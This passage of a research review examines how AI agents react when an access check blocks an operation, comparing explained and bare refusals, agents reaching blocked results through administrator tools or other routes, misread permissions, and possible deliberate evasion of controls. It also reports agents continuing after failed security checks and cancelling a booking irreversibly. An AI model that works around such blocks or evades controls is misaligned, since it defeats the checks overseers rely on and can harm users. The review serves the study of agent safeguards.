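The gate blocked the agents about a quarter less often when they knew the reason. The gain in completed tasks could be due to chance, and the largest model completed fewer tasks with explanations than without. The last row comes closest to measuring harmful detours, because it covers policy breaches that the gate's rules did not catch. It rose slightly, but the judge was one of the tested models, and Sankar and colleagues treat its verdicts as approximate. Each model attempted each task only once per version, with some randomness, so the runs could differ even before the gate blocked anything.

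The ARGUS experiment made a similar comparison between two versions with the same tools. Both blocked unprotected actions, one with a generic message and the other with added guidance on how to satisfy the missing condition. When the protective step failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with the generic message and 21 of 33 with guidance. DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. The other two models gained less, one of them because it already completed nearly every task. ARGUS let no violation through in either version, so the guidance did not reduce safety in this experiment.

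An explanation therefore helps an agent that is trying to comply, as long as the gate still blocks the operation. Whether it also helps an attacker remains untested, since Sankar and colleagues ran planted attacks only with explanations switched on and didn't compare them with bare refusals. If a rule has a gap, a precise explanation might help a hijacked agent find it. A designer can reduce that risk by naming the condition the agent must meet, such as having a saved copy, without describing how the check works.

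### Persistence, misread permission or evasion

When an agent tries another route to a blocked operation, the tool call alone may not show why. The agent may be treating the block as an ordinary fault to work around so that it can finish the task. It may have misread its permissions and believe that the other route is allowed. Or it may recognise that somebody has forbidden the action and deliberately evade the control.

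The evidence for persistence is the strongest. The two Qwen models rarely used powerful tools until the ordinary ones failed. Yang and colleagues also printed the reasoning that a small model, Qwen3-4B, produced after a publishing service went down. The reasoning included a plan to try an administrator's tool that could make the change without the usual workflow. It described the missing workflow as a convenience and showed no sign of hiding anything. However, this is only one example, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its choice.

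Parkinson and colleagues' main experiment tests a form of misreading in which the agent does not realise how powerful a tool is. They labelled each tool's description with its privilege level and a cost from 1 to 10. With the labels, the share of tasks in which Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool too early fell from 38.4% to 19.1%, but the share in which it used one at any point fell only from 77.2% to 73.0%. The labels mostly made the model try the ordinary tools first. Adding an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool, and to retry at the same privilege level, cut use at any point to 39.3%. Ignorance of the tools' power therefore explains little of this model's behaviour.

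Labels don't forbid anything, so these agents may have understood correctly that they could use every tool. Ma and colleagues' tasks, by contrast, stated their security requirements. In the 68 runs where the agent continued after a negative verification result, it had the relevant facts in its text. It may still have misread the rule, rather than the facts, by taking the requirement to mean "do this if you can".

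*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tests permission separately from technical access. Its agents had to check the free disk space on a server where the login worked but the login notice prohibited them from entering. In some runs, the agents' instructions also included a claim that the owner had authorised the check. Claude Code agents followed the notice instead and stopped. Because they could have continued, stopping shows a response to the prohibition itself, which tests with broken tools cannot show.

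Evidence of deliberate evasion must show that an agent understood the prohibition and acted to defeat it, for example by concealing the action or behaving differently when it believed nobody was watching. Neither ToolPrivBench nor the Detour study varied whether the agent thought somebody was watching, and their results neither demonstrate deliberate evasion nor rule it out.

The reason an agent tries another route affects which remedies work. A persistent agent needs a legitimate way to finish its task, and one that has misread its permissions needs a clearer rule. Neither remedy helps with an agent that intends to evade the control. A check at the point where the action takes effect works in all three cases, because it does not depend on why the agent made the call.

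### Absent and refused operations

If a refusal prompts agents to try again, they might attempt fewer workarounds when the operation is missing altogether. No published study appears to have tested this by giving the same agents the same tasks, with the operation missing in one version and refused in the other, and counting the workarounds.

Agents may try to call a tool even when it is unavailable. In Parkinson and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B called a tool that did not exist in 96 of 544 tasks, and in 296 when the tools carried privilege labels. Sankar and colleagues recorded 551 invalid calls, nearly all from telephone-support agents trying to use tools belonging to the customer's device. These calls had no effect, but they took up turns the agent could have used to work on the task or tell the user about the problem.

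Several experiments compare something close:

- Uppala's tool-filtering study compared removing tools with forbidding them in the prompt, and included no condition in which a check refused the call.
- Santos-Grueiro's four-episode test varied how many unusable actions the model could propose, but did not follow what the agent did after each block.
- Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, where the agent should act in one version and hold back in the other. Some pairs involve a missing tool and others a failing tool, but none of the eight categories is a refusal by an access check.
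- *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) compared a search tool that refused with one that returned an empty list, on questions its documents could not answer. Two models declined to answer 79.5% of the time after a bare refusal and 79.4% after an empty list. An explanation raised this to 83.7%, and a direct instruction to 92.5%.

The search experiment suggests that an unexplained refusal may affect models much as an empty search result does. However, the experiment measured whether models made up an answer, and an empty search result differs from a missing tool. Another model in the study, Search-R1, almost never declined to answer. When its searches were refused, it searched more and then answered anyway.

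AgentAbstain also shows why a study of detours should record both whether and when an agent stops. When asked to cancel a flight and book another, some agents cancelled first and then found that no suitable flight was available. They reported the problem accurately, but the traveller had already lost the seat.

A direct test could give an agent access to the shop's accounts and ask it to delete one. In the first version, the interface would have no deletion tool. In the second, a check would refuse the call and explain why, and in the third, the check would refuse without explanation. Researchers would count how often the agent retried, tried other tools, used stray credentials or reported honestly to the user. They would also need a version in which the call failed because of a temporary fault, to separate the agent's response to a prohibition from its ordinary persistence.
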